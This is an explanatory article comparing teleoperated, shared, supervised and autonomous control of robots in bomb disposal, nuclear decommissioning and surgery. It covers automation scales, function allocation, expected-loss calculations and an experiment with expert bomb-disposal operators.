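# When Remote Human Control Is Safer than Autonomy in Hazardous Robotic Work

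## Teleoperated, supervised and autonomous robots, and what makes their work overseeable

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance, commanding its movements continuously and seeing the result through cameras or other sensors. The practice began in nuclear research in the 1940s and 1950s, when Raymond Goertz built manipulators that let people handle radioactive material from behind shielded walls (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, *Telerobotics*, 2016). The first models used banks of on-off switches and were slow and rather awkward to operate. Goertz then connected pairs of arms with gears and cables, which let operators use natural hand motions and feel what the far arm touched, but they had to stay close by. Electrical links later allowed them to work from farther away. Police now send descendants of these machines to suspected bombs, and surgeons use them to operate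 on patients.

Software can do part or all of the operator's work. Under shared control, the person and the machine steer at the same time. Under supervised control, the machine carries out steps that a person has set or approved, while the person watches and can intervene. In autonomous operation, the machine chooses and carries out its steps without a person approving or watching each one.

Bomb disposal, nuclear cleanup and surgery are worth comparing because distance protects the worker in the first two but does not protect the patient in the third. In bomb disposal and nuclear cleanup, the robot keeps the worker out of danger whether it is teleoperated, supervised or autonomous. A technician a mile from the blast is just as safe when steering badly, but mistakes can still ruin the job, damage the building or hurt anyone nearby. In surgery, the patient is under the instruments whoever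 or whatever moves them, so remote control has to be justified by the quality of the work, for instance by making it possible to operate through small incisions. The comparison helps separate the benefit of having a robot from the benefit of having a person steer it, which people tend to confuse when they argue about keeping humans in control.

### One bag, four ways to pick it up

Suppose police want to move a bag left on a station platform into a blast-proof container. Seattle's bomb squad could use its four-legged robot, which has a 360-degree camera and an arm that can grasp, lift and carry. Technicians can operate it from up to a mile away, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026). Under teleoperation, the technician studies the video, decides where to grip the bag and moves a hand controller, and the arm copies the movement.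 The technician does all the perceiving and planning and controls every movement. In the simplest case, the technician stops the arm by no longer moving the controller.

With shared control, the technician still guides the gripper towards the bag, but software adjusts the motion. It might keep the arm clear of the platform edge or hold the grip steady during a long carry. Engineers call these programmed boundaries and guide rails virtual fixtures. Niemeyer and colleagues repeat a comparison with a ruler, which helps a person draw a line faster and straighter than freehand. The person can still stop the arm, but the software can now also block a movement that the person wants.

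Under supervised control, the technician instead marks the bag on a screen, approves a proposed grasp, and watches the arm carry it out with a stop button in reach. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced the idea in 1967, modeling it on a boss who gives a human subordinate general instructions and gets summaries back. Smíšek writes in *Systematic Framework for Teleoperation with Haptic Shared Control* that direct control is flexible but requires constant attention, while automation performs better on predictable, repetitive tasks.

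In autonomous operation, sensors pick out the bag and software classifies it as suspect, plans the grasp and drives the arm. A technician may learn of this only from a message that the bag is in the container. In 2021 this was still some way from practice. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, reported that robots in disaster response and nuclear decommissioning always had a human in the loop, and gave three reasons: sites such as collapsed buildings are unstructured and keep changing, the work calls for human judgement on incomplete information, and high-consequence industries are conservative and do not trust autonomous systems. After the 2011 meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, that distrust led operators to drive the robots by pure teleoperation, although the machines had various autonomous functions.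 The industry's distrust does not by itself show that teleoperation was the safer choice.

| | Teleoperation | Shared control | Supervised control | Autonomous operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who perceives the bag | Person, through cameras | Person, through cameras; software, through sensors | Software and person, who checks the picture | Software |
| Who plans the grasp | Person | Person, within programmed limits | Software proposes; person sets or approves | Software |
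| Who moves the arm | Person | Both at once | Software | Software |
| Who can stop it | Person | Person; software can also block a movement | Person, by intervening; software, at programmed limits | Software; a person only if one is watching |

Researchers use these words loosely, so readers have to check what an "autonomous" robot did. In one much-discussed type of experiment, "autonomy" means that the operator clicks a destination on a map and the robot drives there, which is supervised control under the definitions above.

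### How a command travels

A teleoperation system has three main components, which *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025) lists as a leader device in the operator's hand, a follower device that touches the world, and a communication channel between them. (Older texts call the two devices master and slave.) The leader may be a joystick whose displacement sets the robot's speed, which suits vehicles. For arms it is more often a mechanism that measures the position of the hand. Software then converts the hand's position into a target for the remote arm:

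$$x_{\text{target}} = s \cdot x_{\text{hand}} + x_{\text{offset}}$$

Here *s* is a scale factor. With *s* = 0.2, five centimetres of hand movement become one centimetre at the tool, which is a large part of the appeal for fine work. The offset allows for clutching, in which the operator disconnects the controller, moves the hand back to a comfortable place and reconnects, like lifting a computer mouse to reposition it.

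The target then crosses the link, which may be a cable, a radio connection or a computer network. In *TeleMoMa* (2024), a teleoperation system for robots that both drive and grasp, the link also compensates for parts of a command that go missing when devices run at different rates or the network lags. Some of the numbers that reach the robot can therefore come from software rather than the operator's hand.

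At the far end, a local controller pushes the arm towards its target. A common rule, set out by Niemeyer and colleagues, makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to the target:

$$F = -K\,(x_{\text{arm}} - x_{\text{target}}) - B\,(v_{\text{arm}} - v_{\text{target}})$$

*K* is the stiffness of the spring, *B* is the strength of the damping and *v* is velocity. Under this rule, if the bag's strap catches on a bench and the operator keeps pulling, the arm lags behind its target and the force grows with the gap. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, a lag of four centimetres produces a force of 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two kilograms, and the video may show very little of it.

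Operators get most of their feedback from cameras. Relying on sight alone can put a heavy load on the operator and lets performance drop when something blocks part of the view, according to *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026). Engineers usually propose force feedback as a remedy, with motors in the hand controller that push back when the remote arm meets resistance. In one basic method, the controller feeds back the spring force from the rule above, which is very stable but also makes the operator feel the arm's own friction and inertia. In the other, a sensor at the tip measures contact directly. This gives a clearer feel but makes the system less stable, because against a hard surface a small hand movement can produce a large force that comes straight back to the hand.

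That trade-off and the price of the hardware have kept force feedback rare in industry. *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation* (2026) adds that delays of only 20 to 100 milliseconds can badly degrade the work. Many systems operate without force feedback. For example, the surgeon in New York who removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg in 2001 relied on the picture alone.

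A dead man's switch is a trigger or pedal that the operator must keep pressed for the robot to move, so letting go stops it. If the communication link breaks, the switch helps only if the arm's own controller responds to the lost signal as it would to a release. Designers also have to choose what the arm does when the operator disconnects. Most systems hold it still or let it give way to outside forces, but Niemeyer and colleagues note that it can also keep its momentum, as a phone screen keeps scrolling after the finger lifts. An operator who has not learned which of these to expect could be surprised by how the arm moves, possibly while it is next to a bomb.

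### Four tests of oversight

A robot's work is overseeable if a person can see what the machine is doing, understand it, stop it in time, and establish afterwards who decided what. Teleoperated robots can fail some of these tests even though a person does everything, and software-driven robots can pass tests that teleoperated ones fail.

Much of the evidence here comes from one experiment, reported in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016), in which people drove a simulated robot through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze and back. The experiment produced usable data from 23 people. Each person drove one run by joystick. In another, they clicked destinations on a map, and software planned the route and steered around obstacles. In a third, they could switch between the two methods with a button. The experimenters distracted the drivers with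 puzzles about rotated shapes on one stretch of the route and added noise to the robot's laser scanner on another. The map-driven run counts as supervised control because a person set the goals, but the robot drove itself between clicks.

How much an operator can see depends more on the sensors and the display than on who steers. When teleoperated robots searched the rubble of the World Trade Center in 2001, dust and poor lighting left their exhausted operators with very little sensor information, and these conditions led to mistakes (Chiou et al., 2021). The self-driving robot in the maze gave a better view, because its screen showed the camera picture beside a map with the robot's position, the walls and the obstacles that the laser had detected.

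The same map let bystanders see where the robot was going next. An arrow marked the current goal, and a green line showed the path the software had planned. When someone drives with a joystick, only the operator knows the plan, and a commander who is watching has to guess. Even the operator can misread a teleoperated arm. If the arm's gears do not yield to outside forces, spring-type force feedback may hide contact with the environment entirely, so the operator could feel nothing while the gripper crushes the bag.

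In the maze experiment, joystick drivers could stop the robot at any time but still averaged 2.43 collisions per run, compared with 0.61 when the software drove. Recordings showed that most of the joystick drivers' collisions happened when they tried to drive and solve puzzles at the same time. The experimenters had told everyone to put the puzzles first, so the result applies to distracted operators, and the gap should be smaller for a squad that lets its technician concentrate. The software was also slower, at 484 seconds per run compared with 430, and when it got the robot stuck in a corner, the person had to free it by joystick. Drivers who could switch between the joystick and the software at will did best overall, averaging 0.57 collisions and 414 seconds per run.

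An operator can stop a self-driving robot with a button that returns control to them, provided the button keeps working. Chiou and colleagues later let software switch modes too, and on a physical robot this led to conflicts for control between the operator and the software. If software can reverse a stop a moment later, the operator cannot rely on the button.

Finding out who or what caused a failure depends on records. Suppose the arm jerks, the bag falls and nobody logged the commands. The cause could be the operator's hand, a value filled in by the channel or the arm's own controller, but the operator will probably be blamed for having held the controls. In the maze study, Chiou and colleagues recorded the control mode at each time step, the time and place of every switch, the joystick movements and the velocity commands. With a log like that, an investigator can tell a person's decision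 from the software's. A bomb squad could keep the same log for a robot it steers by hand.

Without the person who clicks on the map, the robot is fully autonomous. If the display and log stay in place, its work is still visible to anyone who looks, understandable, and attributable at least to the person who switched it on. But the robot is harder to stop, because nobody may be watching.

### Ten levels of automation, and why one number is too coarse

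The best-known scale of automation comes from a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed ten levels. In the version usually reprinted, the human does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards, and at level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the human. The step from level 6 to level 7 matters most for oversight, because a person who learns of an action only afterwards cannot stop it.

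The scale is useful for rating a single decision, but one number can mislead when applied to a whole robot. Portland's bomb squad has a four-legged robot that a police officer operates by remote control, according to KYKN's *Portland Police Agencies Introduce Advanced 4-Legged Robot* (2025). Yet it climbs stairs, picks up items and opens doors on single commands, and has limited collision avoidance. The officer's choice of where to send it belongs at level 1, opening a door is closer to level 5, and swerving away from a wall would be level 7 or higher. An average of these levels would not describe any of the three actions. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) notes more generally that different levels can apply to each task. The six-level scale for cars and the scale for surgical robots have the same problem when one machine does several things.

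*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, each of which can have its own level of automation. A robot might automatically scan the bag and flag a likely detonator, while the technician decides whether to lift and controls the lifting. The level can also change during a task, as it did in the maze whenever a driver pressed the button.

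Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, also objects that a single scale implies that more automation always means less human control, and proposes a separate axis for each. For example, researchers have proposed surgical instruments that automatically follow the beating of the heart, so that the surgeon works on what looks and feels like a still organ. Such instruments would be highly automated, but the surgeon would still decide every cut. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the argument and identifies two opposite failures, too much automation with too little human control and the reverse. Two axes don't settle who has the last word when surgeon and software disagree, but they can describe a robot that is both highly automated and easy to stop, which a single scale cannot.

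## Dividing a dangerous job into steps and choosing who controls each

A robot may need a different control mode for each task in a dangerous job, so planners have to choose a mode for each one. Engineers call this function allocation. For decades they relied on lists of what people do better and what machines do better. The best known, which Paul Fitts published in 1951, assigned improvisation and judgement to people, and speed, force and repetition to machines. *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, advises them to challenge any company that relies on such a list alone. Machines can now do many of the tasks on the human side, and people and machines often share a task.

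ONR's alternative is to identify the functions, set criteria, allocate the functions and then check the result. For a robot, this becomes:

1. List the steps of the job.
2. Split each step into sensing, analysis, decision and action.
3. Mark the irreversible steps.
4. Work out how long a person would have to notice an error in each step and stop it.
5. Assign a mode to each step.
6. Test the arrangement.
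7. Record the choice and the reason for it.

ONR wants the criteria settled before anyone decides who controls each step, to avoid retrospective bias. A site that has already bought an autonomous robot can easily find criteria that favour using it.

### Listing the steps and splitting each into four

Suppose a robot has to cut a length of contaminated pipe out of a sealed room. It drives to the pipe, identifies it, lines up a saw, cuts, and puts the piece in a drum. Treating the whole job as one step would be too coarse, because driving and cutting carry different risks. ONR suggests dividing functions until they contain no further control task or involve only a single actuator. A robot planner can usually stop sooner, at steps that begin and end with the robot standing still, because a person and the software can safely hand over control at those points.

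Each step can be divided into sensing, analysis, decision and action, following the model by Parasuraman and colleagues. In cutting a pipe, sensing means collecting camera images and radiation readings, analysis means working out which pipe it is and whether it is empty, decision means choosing whether and where to cut, and action means moving the saw.

Dividing the job into steps can reveal a danger that the label "teleoperation" hides. An operator may steer the saw perfectly and still cut a live pipe because software mislabeled the pipe on the screen and the operator had no other way to check. Teleoperation then protects the site from the software's steering errors but not from its labeling error. To check the software's analysis, the operator needs a separate source, such as the raw camera picture and a drawing of the room.

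*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 123 works for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Nearly all the works that dealt with keeping people involved gave people authority over decisions and machines the routine or monotonous work. These works mostly recommended levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, where the computer acts after a person approves or fails to veto.

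One argument for leaving decisions to people was that machines lacked judgement. The review goes back to the 1980s, and AI has improved so much since then that this argument is now weak. The other argument was that people who make the decisions stay aware of the situation and keep their skills, which is true however good the software gets.

### Irreversible steps and the time to stop them

A first allocation for the pipe job might look like this. The times are invented.

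| Step | Can anyone undo an error? | Time to notice and stop it | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the pipe | Usually, by driving back | 5 seconds | Autonomous operation in a fenced area |
| Identify the pipe | Yes, until the cut | Several minutes | Supervised control |
| Line up the saw | Yes, while the blade is off | Several minutes | Shared control |
| Cut | No | 4 seconds | Teleoperation with an automatic stop |
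| Put the piece in the drum | Usually, by picking it up again | Under 1 second | Supervised control with an automatic grip check |

The second column covers errors because a step that is harmless when it goes well can do irreversible damage when it goes badly. Driving, for example, is reversible unless the robot knocks a valve off the wall. The table also shows that the best time to check the identification is before the cut, when the robot can stand still indefinitely and a mistake can easily be caught. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a safety consultancy's report for ONR, describes the related safeguard of testing a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a software replica of the real thing, before using it.

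If the saw advances at 5 millimetres per second and the next pipe is 20 millimetres behind the first, the blade reaches it in four seconds. In that time, the picture has to reach the operator, the operator has to recognise the problem, the stop command has to travel back and the blade has to halt. If all that takes five seconds, even an attentive operator can't stop the blade before it hits the second pipe.

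ONR's safety principles call for automatic protection, without human intervention, against any fault that develops quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes. That figure applies to faults in nuclear plant, which staff must first diagnose, so it does not rule out a teleoperator who is already watching the blade. But it shows how little a cautious regulator expects from a person who has to work out what is happening before acting.

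ONR also wants designers to minimise dependence on human action for keeping a plant safe. This is compatible with the advice to leave decisions to people if software may always stop the robot but only a person may start an irreversible step. A needless stop usually just delays the work, whereas a wrong cut can flood the room. Designers still have to check that stopping is safe, because a heavy piece of pipe left hanging over a tank is still a hazard.

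### Assigning the modes, testing them and recording why

In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), the operator picks teleoperation, shared or automatic control for each skill in a task. People typically do more in the early stages, when someone has to understand the scene and choose a target, and the robot does more once the work is stable and repetitive. Whenever the operator engages the controller's grip, their command overrides the robot's planned path.

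The robot teams in *MOSAIC* (2026) work autonomously whenever possible and shift towards teleoperation when they need help. At some locations, a robot pauses its mission and waits for an operator to suggest where to measure. This default saves a lot of human labour, but it is only as safe as the method for recognising when a robot needs help. The construction robot's arrangement seems the better starting point for irreversible steps, because a person must choose automatic control before the robot can use it.

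ONR lists several bad reasons for assigning a step to a person or a machine, including copying another industry, picking the cheapest option and using whatever a commercial product offers. Another, especially relevant to teleoperation, is assuming that an operator can do a step because the technology cannot do it reliably. Sometimes neither can, and the job needs a different tool or plan.

An allocation that looks fine for each step can also fail over the whole job. An operator might manage any one of six delicate cuts but not all six in a row. Parasuraman and colleagues note that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, so automating the easy steps may leave the operator with long waits between difficult ones. ONR asks inspectors to look at the whole job, and at whether an allocation that suits normal running still works when something has gone wrong.

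Testing has to cover every mode the robot might use, including fallback modes. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) recommends analysing the hazards of each potential deployment mode and assuming that existing training data is no longer adequate when an AI system moves to a new operation. A robot that learned to recognise pipes in one building would need to be tested again in the next. Because tests are artificial, ONR expects sites to keep monitoring the arrangement once real work begins.

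The record should give the mode for each step, the reason for it and the criteria that decided it, so that someone can revisit the decision when the robot or the site changes. A summary figure is not enough. The construction system's "subtask allocation ratio", for example, averages the human share of control across all the skills in a task, so it does not show who controlled a particular step, such as the cut.

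### Comparing modes by expected loss

With the steps on paper, a planner can compare modes for any one of them. Let *p* be the probability of an error in the step and *c* the catch probability, the chance that someone or something notices the error and stops it before it does harm. *H* is the harm from an uncaught error, and *T* is the cost of the extra time that the mode takes. Then

$$\text{expected loss} = p\,(1-c)\,H + T$$

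*H* and *T* must be in the same unit, such as the cost of an hour's work by the crew. The numbers below are invented. The teleoperator makes twice as many errors as the software but catches most of them by watching the tool, while the autonomous robot has only its automatic stop to catch errors.

| | Teleoperation | Autonomous operation |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability *p* | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Catch probability *c* | 0.8 | 0.3 |
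| Uncaught errors per step, *p*(1 − *c*) | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Extra time cost *T* | 3 | 0 |
| Expected loss if *H* = 100 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Expected loss if *H* = 500 | 7 | 7 |
| Expected loss if *H* = 2,000 | 19 | 28 |

Teleoperation prevents 0.006 uncaught errors per step but takes 3 units more time. It is therefore the better choice when *H* exceeds 3 ÷ 0.006, or 500 units, even though its operator errs twice as often. Below 500, the extra time outweighs the harm prevented. So it can make sense for one robot to have several modes. If these figures applied to both the drum and the cut, autonomy would be better for the drum, where an error means picking a piece of pipe off the floor, and teleoperation would be better for the cut, where an error means cutting into a live pipe.

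Supervised control can be better than both autonomy and teleoperation. Suppose software makes the cut with the same error probability of 0.02 while a person watches, which adds 1 unit of time. If the person and the automatic stop together catch 70% of the errors, the probability of an uncaught error falls to 0.006 per step, which is lower than under teleoperation, and supervision adds less time. If they catch only 40%, supervised control is never the best of the three, because autonomy is better below *H* = 500 and teleoperation is better above it. Supervised control therefore depends on how well people watch, and their attention lapses when nothing happens for a long time.

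Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a fuller criterion of this kind for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures, which includes false alarms as well as misses. The simpler formula has no term for false alarms, so the loss they cause has to be included in *T*, and that loss can be large. Suppose a more sensitive automatic stop raises the autonomous robot's catch probability from 0.3 to 0.6 but also halts the robot needlessly on one step in twenty, losing 40 units each time. The false alarms lose an average of 2 units per step, so the new stop is worth having only if *H* exceeds about 330.

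### What reverses the result

If that stop caused no false alarms, it would remove the case for teleoperation. At a catch probability of 0.6, the autonomous robot lets through 0.008 errors per step, the same as the teleoperator, and it still works faster. Even an improvement to 0.5 would raise the break-even harm from 500 to 1,500. Designers can also make errors less harmful, for instance with a fence that keeps the robot away from anything fragile or a mechanical limit on how far the saw can travel. Adelard points out that tight limits give up some of the benefit of using AI, but the loss is probably small for a saw that makes only one kind of cut.

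Fatigue has the opposite effect. If it raises the teleoperator's error probability from 0.04 to 0.05 and lowers the catch probability from 0.8 to 0.7, uncaught errors rise from 0.008 to 0.015 per step, and autonomy is then better at every level of harm. An allocation based on measurements of a fresh operator would therefore be wrong once the operator tired. Planners can shorten shifts or change the allocation during the job. Dickerson and colleagues describe an assembly system that gives the robot more of the tasks when the human worker slows down or makes too many errors, and returns them when the worker recovers. All the works in their review that dealt with keeping people involved favoured changing the allocation in this way over keeping it fixed, and most favoured having a person control the change.

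Danger can also grow with time on site, as when a roof is failing or a tank is leaking. Suppose each minute adds a 0.0002 chance of a collapse that does the same harm *H*. If teleoperation takes 20 minutes longer, the delay adds 0.004 to its 0.008 chance of harm from uncaught errors, and the break-even harm rises from 500 to 1,500. If it takes 30 minutes longer, the two modes are equally likely to end in harm, so teleoperation takes more time without being safer. For ageing nuclear facilities, ONR lists the need for time-critical solutions among the factors in an allocation. The formula includes this danger only if the planner counts it separately from the crew's wages.

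### Why *p* and *c* are hard to measure

Errors are rare, so estimating their probability takes many trials. To distinguish an error probability of 0.02 from one of 0.04 by the usual statistical standards, a team would need roughly 1,100 trials of each mode. The catch probability is harder to estimate because only trials with errors provide data on it. If a thousand autonomous cuts produce 20 errors and the automatic stop catches 6, the best estimate of *c* is 0.3, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.54. Even if every other number were exact, the break-even harm could be anywhere from about 310 to 2,500.

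Errors are also hard to define. A simulated robot hitting a wall is easy to count, but a teleoperator who drifts two millimetres off line and corrects the movement has arguably made an error and caught it, and the log shows only a slightly crooked path. Leaving out such corrections makes the operator seem to err less often and to catch a smaller share of errors. Adelard describes a similar problem with AI, which people tend to use where nobody can specify the right output for every input. An autonomous system may reach its goal by a route so unusual that a supervisor mistakes it for a failure.

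A robot team could estimate *c* by occasionally showing the operator a wrong pipe label while the blade is locked and recording whether the operator catches it. According to Dickerson and colleagues, US airport baggage screeners already get similar training trials mixed in with their real work, to maintain their ability to spot very rare targets. The robot team's estimate would probably be too high if operators knew a test was coming or if the planted errors were easier to see than real ones.

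For AI software, *p* is hard to estimate. Many AI systems report a confidence value with each output, but Adelard warns against treating it as a probability or basing reliability calculations on it, so it is not a safe substitute for 1 − *p*. Testers also cannot safely assume that a system that handled two similar images correctly will handle one in between. Retraining can introduce new errors in places unrelated to the fix, so old measurements of *p* may not apply to the updated version. Numbers from other sites are also hard to use, because *Mini-Review of Variable Autonomy for Mobile Manipulation* finds too little benchmarking across domains to compare autonomy policies easily.

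Perhaps this is why such calculations are uncommon. About 24% of the works that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed used quantitative methods, and another 27% combined them with descriptive ones. The formula can still help without exact inputs. A planner can calculate the break-even harm for the most and least favourable plausible values, then check whether the real harm is clearly outside that range. If an uncaught error would cause 50,000 units of harm, it hardly matters whether the threshold is 310 or 2,500. If it would cause 800, the calculation can't settle the choice, and the team should either collect more data or find a way to make the error less harmful.

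### One fault in many robots

The calculation treats errors as independent. This is a fair approximation for different human operators, though a misleading display they share can cause them all to make the same mistake. The assumption is much less safe for copies of the same software. Adelard notes that failures of AI components are in principle systematic, meaning that particular inputs cause them. Engineers treat these failures as random only because nobody can list the inputs in advance. If a certain reflection makes one robot mistake a live pipe for an empty one, every robot with that software is likely to make the same mistake under the same reflection.

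If 50 autonomous robots each have a 1.4% chance of an uncaught error on a given step, they produce 0.7 uncaught errors on average, whether or not the errors are independent. With independent errors, the chance that ten or more robots fail together is around two in a billion. If a single shared fault causes all the errors, there is a 1.4% chance that all 50 fail at once. The expected loss is the same in both cases only if 50 simultaneous accidents do exactly 50 times the harm of one. They could easily do more, because a site with one emergency crew can deal with one flooded room but not with 50.

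Shared faults also make checks less reliable. If a program and its checker each misread 2% of pipes, and their errors are independent, both would misread the same pipe once in 2,500 cases. If the checker is a copy of the program and uses the same camera picture, both could be wrong once in 50. A person supervising several robots may catch a single error but be unable to respond when all the robots go wrong in the same minute. The trial results also become less informative, because a thousand cuts under the same lamps are weak evidence of how the robots will perform under different ones.

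Sheridan and Parasuraman also discussed criteria other than expected value, and a site with a fleet has good reason to use one. It could limit the probability of losing many robots at once and reject any allocation that exceeds the limit, even one with a lower average loss. It could also install each software update on one robot first and test it in a representative range of pipes and lighting before updating the other 49.

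## Bomb disposal: who steers the robot at each stage

The crew can repeat most steps of a bomb call-out. The robot can drive up to a suspicious object, back away and try again, and the technician can study the picture several times before doing anything. Contact is riskier because any action that physically changes the state of a device could set it off, according to the *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD). (An IED, or improvised explosive device, is a homemade bomb.) It is therefore fairly clear that software can help the robot reach the device, and that a person should control what the robot does to it. How much software should help that person during contact is harder to settle.

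### The stages of a call-out

GICHD divides a task into five phases: initial questioning on arrival, detailed questioning and threat assessment, evaluation and planning, execution, and final disposal and reporting. Three of the five are over before anyone carries out the plan. The guide is for humanitarian teams, and police and military squads have procedures of their own, but the robot's part in a call-out looks roughly like this:

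| Stage | Who controls the robot | Can the crew undo an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Person, or software between points that a person chose | Usually, by backing away |
| Inspection | Person aims the cameras; software may flag objects | Yes, by looking again, if nothing touches the device |
| Decision how to make the device safe | Person, while the robot stands still | Yes, until the robot acts |
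| Action | Person, by teleoperation | No |
| Final check | Person, through the cameras | Only if someone notices before people return |

On the approach, the technician drives the robot by radio, or through a fibre-optic cable where jamming might block the radio. Software can already do much of this work. In trials by Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, a robot dog opened and closed doors autonomously and climbed stairs, according to IET's *MOD successfully trials robot dogs for bomb disposal*. Someone presumably told it which door to open, which would make this supervised control. The trials also automated some of the sensing and analysis, with sensors that classify threats from a distance and drones that use AI to detect threats and people, according to ADS's *Dstl trials bomb disposal robots*.

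People make the decision partly because much of the evidence does not come through the robot. Witnesses may know who left the object and when, but the robot's software lacks this information unless someone enters it. GICHD expects the technician to identify more than one possible course of action and choose among them, generally preferring those that keep people at a distance. *The Quiet Professional* (Carpenter, 2013), a dissertation based on interviews with 23 American bomb disposal personnel, describes US military teams whose members give the leader their views during the mission, because the military treats each of them as an expert.

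In principle, the robot can stand still while the team talks. This can be dangerous in a war zone because, as Carpenter explains, insurgents often watch a team at work and detonate the device when it will do the most harm. At a railway station, a long discussion is more likely to lead to cancelled trains. An allocation of control that suits one squad may therefore be too slow for another.

Recording the technician's commands during the action is worthwhile, especially because Dallas police used a bomb robot to kill a gunman in 2016. Afterwards, someone has to check that nothing dangerous remains. Errors at this stage are easy to make and hard to catch, because a room with a missed hazard looks the same as a safe one.

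### Why software took over driving and balance first

In 2008, Czop, Del Signore and Hacker wrote in *Low-cost semi-autonomous manipulation technique for explosive ordnance disposal robots* that researchers were applying autonomous navigation to bomb disposal robots, but that no robot in the field had autonomous manipulation.

Driving a bomb disposal robot is easier to automate than handling the bomb, partly because driving software can detect many of its own errors. A tilt sensor shows whether the robot is upright, and a laser scanner shows whether it is about to hit a wall, but no sensor detects when the gripper is about to disturb the wrong part of a homemade bomb. Staircases are also much alike and aren't redesigned to defeat robots, whereas homemade bombs take many forms and, as Carpenter notes, the groups that build them change their methods in ever shorter cycles. Software trained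 on older bombs may therefore be wrong about new ones.

Balance has to be automatic for a simpler reason, which is speed. A standing humanoid behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is at height *L* above the ankles and it starts from rest at a small angle θ₀, the tilt grows as

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/L}\right)$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With *L* at one metre, a lean of one degree becomes a lean of twenty degrees in about 1.2 seconds. In that time the operator would have to see the picture tilt, work out which way to lean and get a command back to the robot, and would have to do this all day long while also trying to use the hands.

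Even a robot that drives itself down a corridor without error can bump a suspicious bag at the end, so squads have good reason to end automatic driving some distance short of it.

### Early help for the arm

Czop and colleagues, of the US Navy's bomb disposal technology division, also wanted to automate some of the arm's movements, because controlling every movement of increasingly complex arms was tedious for operators. Their prototype used supervised control. The operator could click on a point for the arm to move to, or enter a distance or an angle. The prototype could also save arm positions, return to them, and replay a recorded series of movements. The Navy team expected these additions to shorten the time spent at the target, and wanted them to be cheap because it treated the robots as expendable.

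Saved positions work well when nothing has moved, for instance when the arm folds away or reaches for a tool on the robot's back. They help much less with an object that is in a new place at every call-out, so later systems planned each motion from the object's current position.

Two years earlier, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had begun building a test bed to measure whether such help works. In *Development of a Test Bed for Evaluating Human-Robot Performance*, Scholtz, Theofanos and Antonishek (2006) pointed out that testers could already evaluate the robots, but squads also needed to know how well operators could use them in critical situations. They had designed tasks for the test bed and were still working out what to measure.

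In 2020, operators of field robots still relied largely on flat camera pictures and on switches and joysticks that move one joint at a time. In *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (2020), Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah compared four ways of controlling a two-armed robot. Their experiment tests operator and robot together, as the NIST team had wanted. In the 2024 journal version, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues suggest that their protocol might serve as a general benchmark, so the field apparently still lacked one almost two decades after the test bed.

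### Twelve experts and a two-armed robot

The robot had two arms, each with seven joints and a three-fingered hand. Twelve people operated it from another room. The paper calls all of them experts, but only six had expertise in bomb disposal, and only three of those were professional bomb technicians. The other six had operated a humanoid robot for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government contest inspired by the Fukushima accident.

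In tests without explosives, the operators put a cylinder into a container, held a box steady with one hand while pulling a cylinder out of it with the other, and opened a cabinet to press a button inside. Each person completed every task twice with each of the four control methods, for 288 runs in all. They trained on each method until they were comfortable with it, and they aimed for accuracy first and speed second.

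In two of the methods, the operator teleoperated the robot by moving a scaled-down copy of its arms, and the real arms followed at once. One version showed the operator four camera pictures, and the other added a three-dimensional view built from laser measurements. In the remaining two methods, the operator supervised the robot through a computer screen. In the manual version, the operator dragged a pair of virtual hands to where the real ones should go, software planned the motion and showed it as an animation, and the robot moved only after the operator approved. In the assisted version, the software also proposed where the hands should go next, and the operator could approve the proposal or reject it and place the hands manually.

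| | Replica arms, cameras | Replica arms, cameras and 3D view | Screen, operator places hands | Screen, software proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Teleoperation | Teleoperation | Supervised control | Supervised control |
| Task time | Shortest on average | Longer than with cameras alone | Longest | No significant difference from either replica-arm method |
| Collisions with the target object | More than with proposals | More than with proposals | More than with proposals | Fewest |
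| Repeated grasps | No clear difference from the 3D version | No clear difference from the camera version | More than with proposals | Fewer than when the operator placed the hands |
| Total workload score (NASA-TLX) | Higher than with proposals | Higher than with proposals | Higher than with proposals | Lowest |

Earlier studies with surgical robots found that teleoperation was fast but less accurate than methods that gave the robot a larger role. Here, proposals gave operators that accuracy without a significant loss of time. With proposals, the robot bumped into the target less often than with any other method, and it also hit the surroundings less. It accidentally moved the target less often than under teleoperation. Both groups of operators reported less mental demand, physical demand and effort with proposals than with the other methods.

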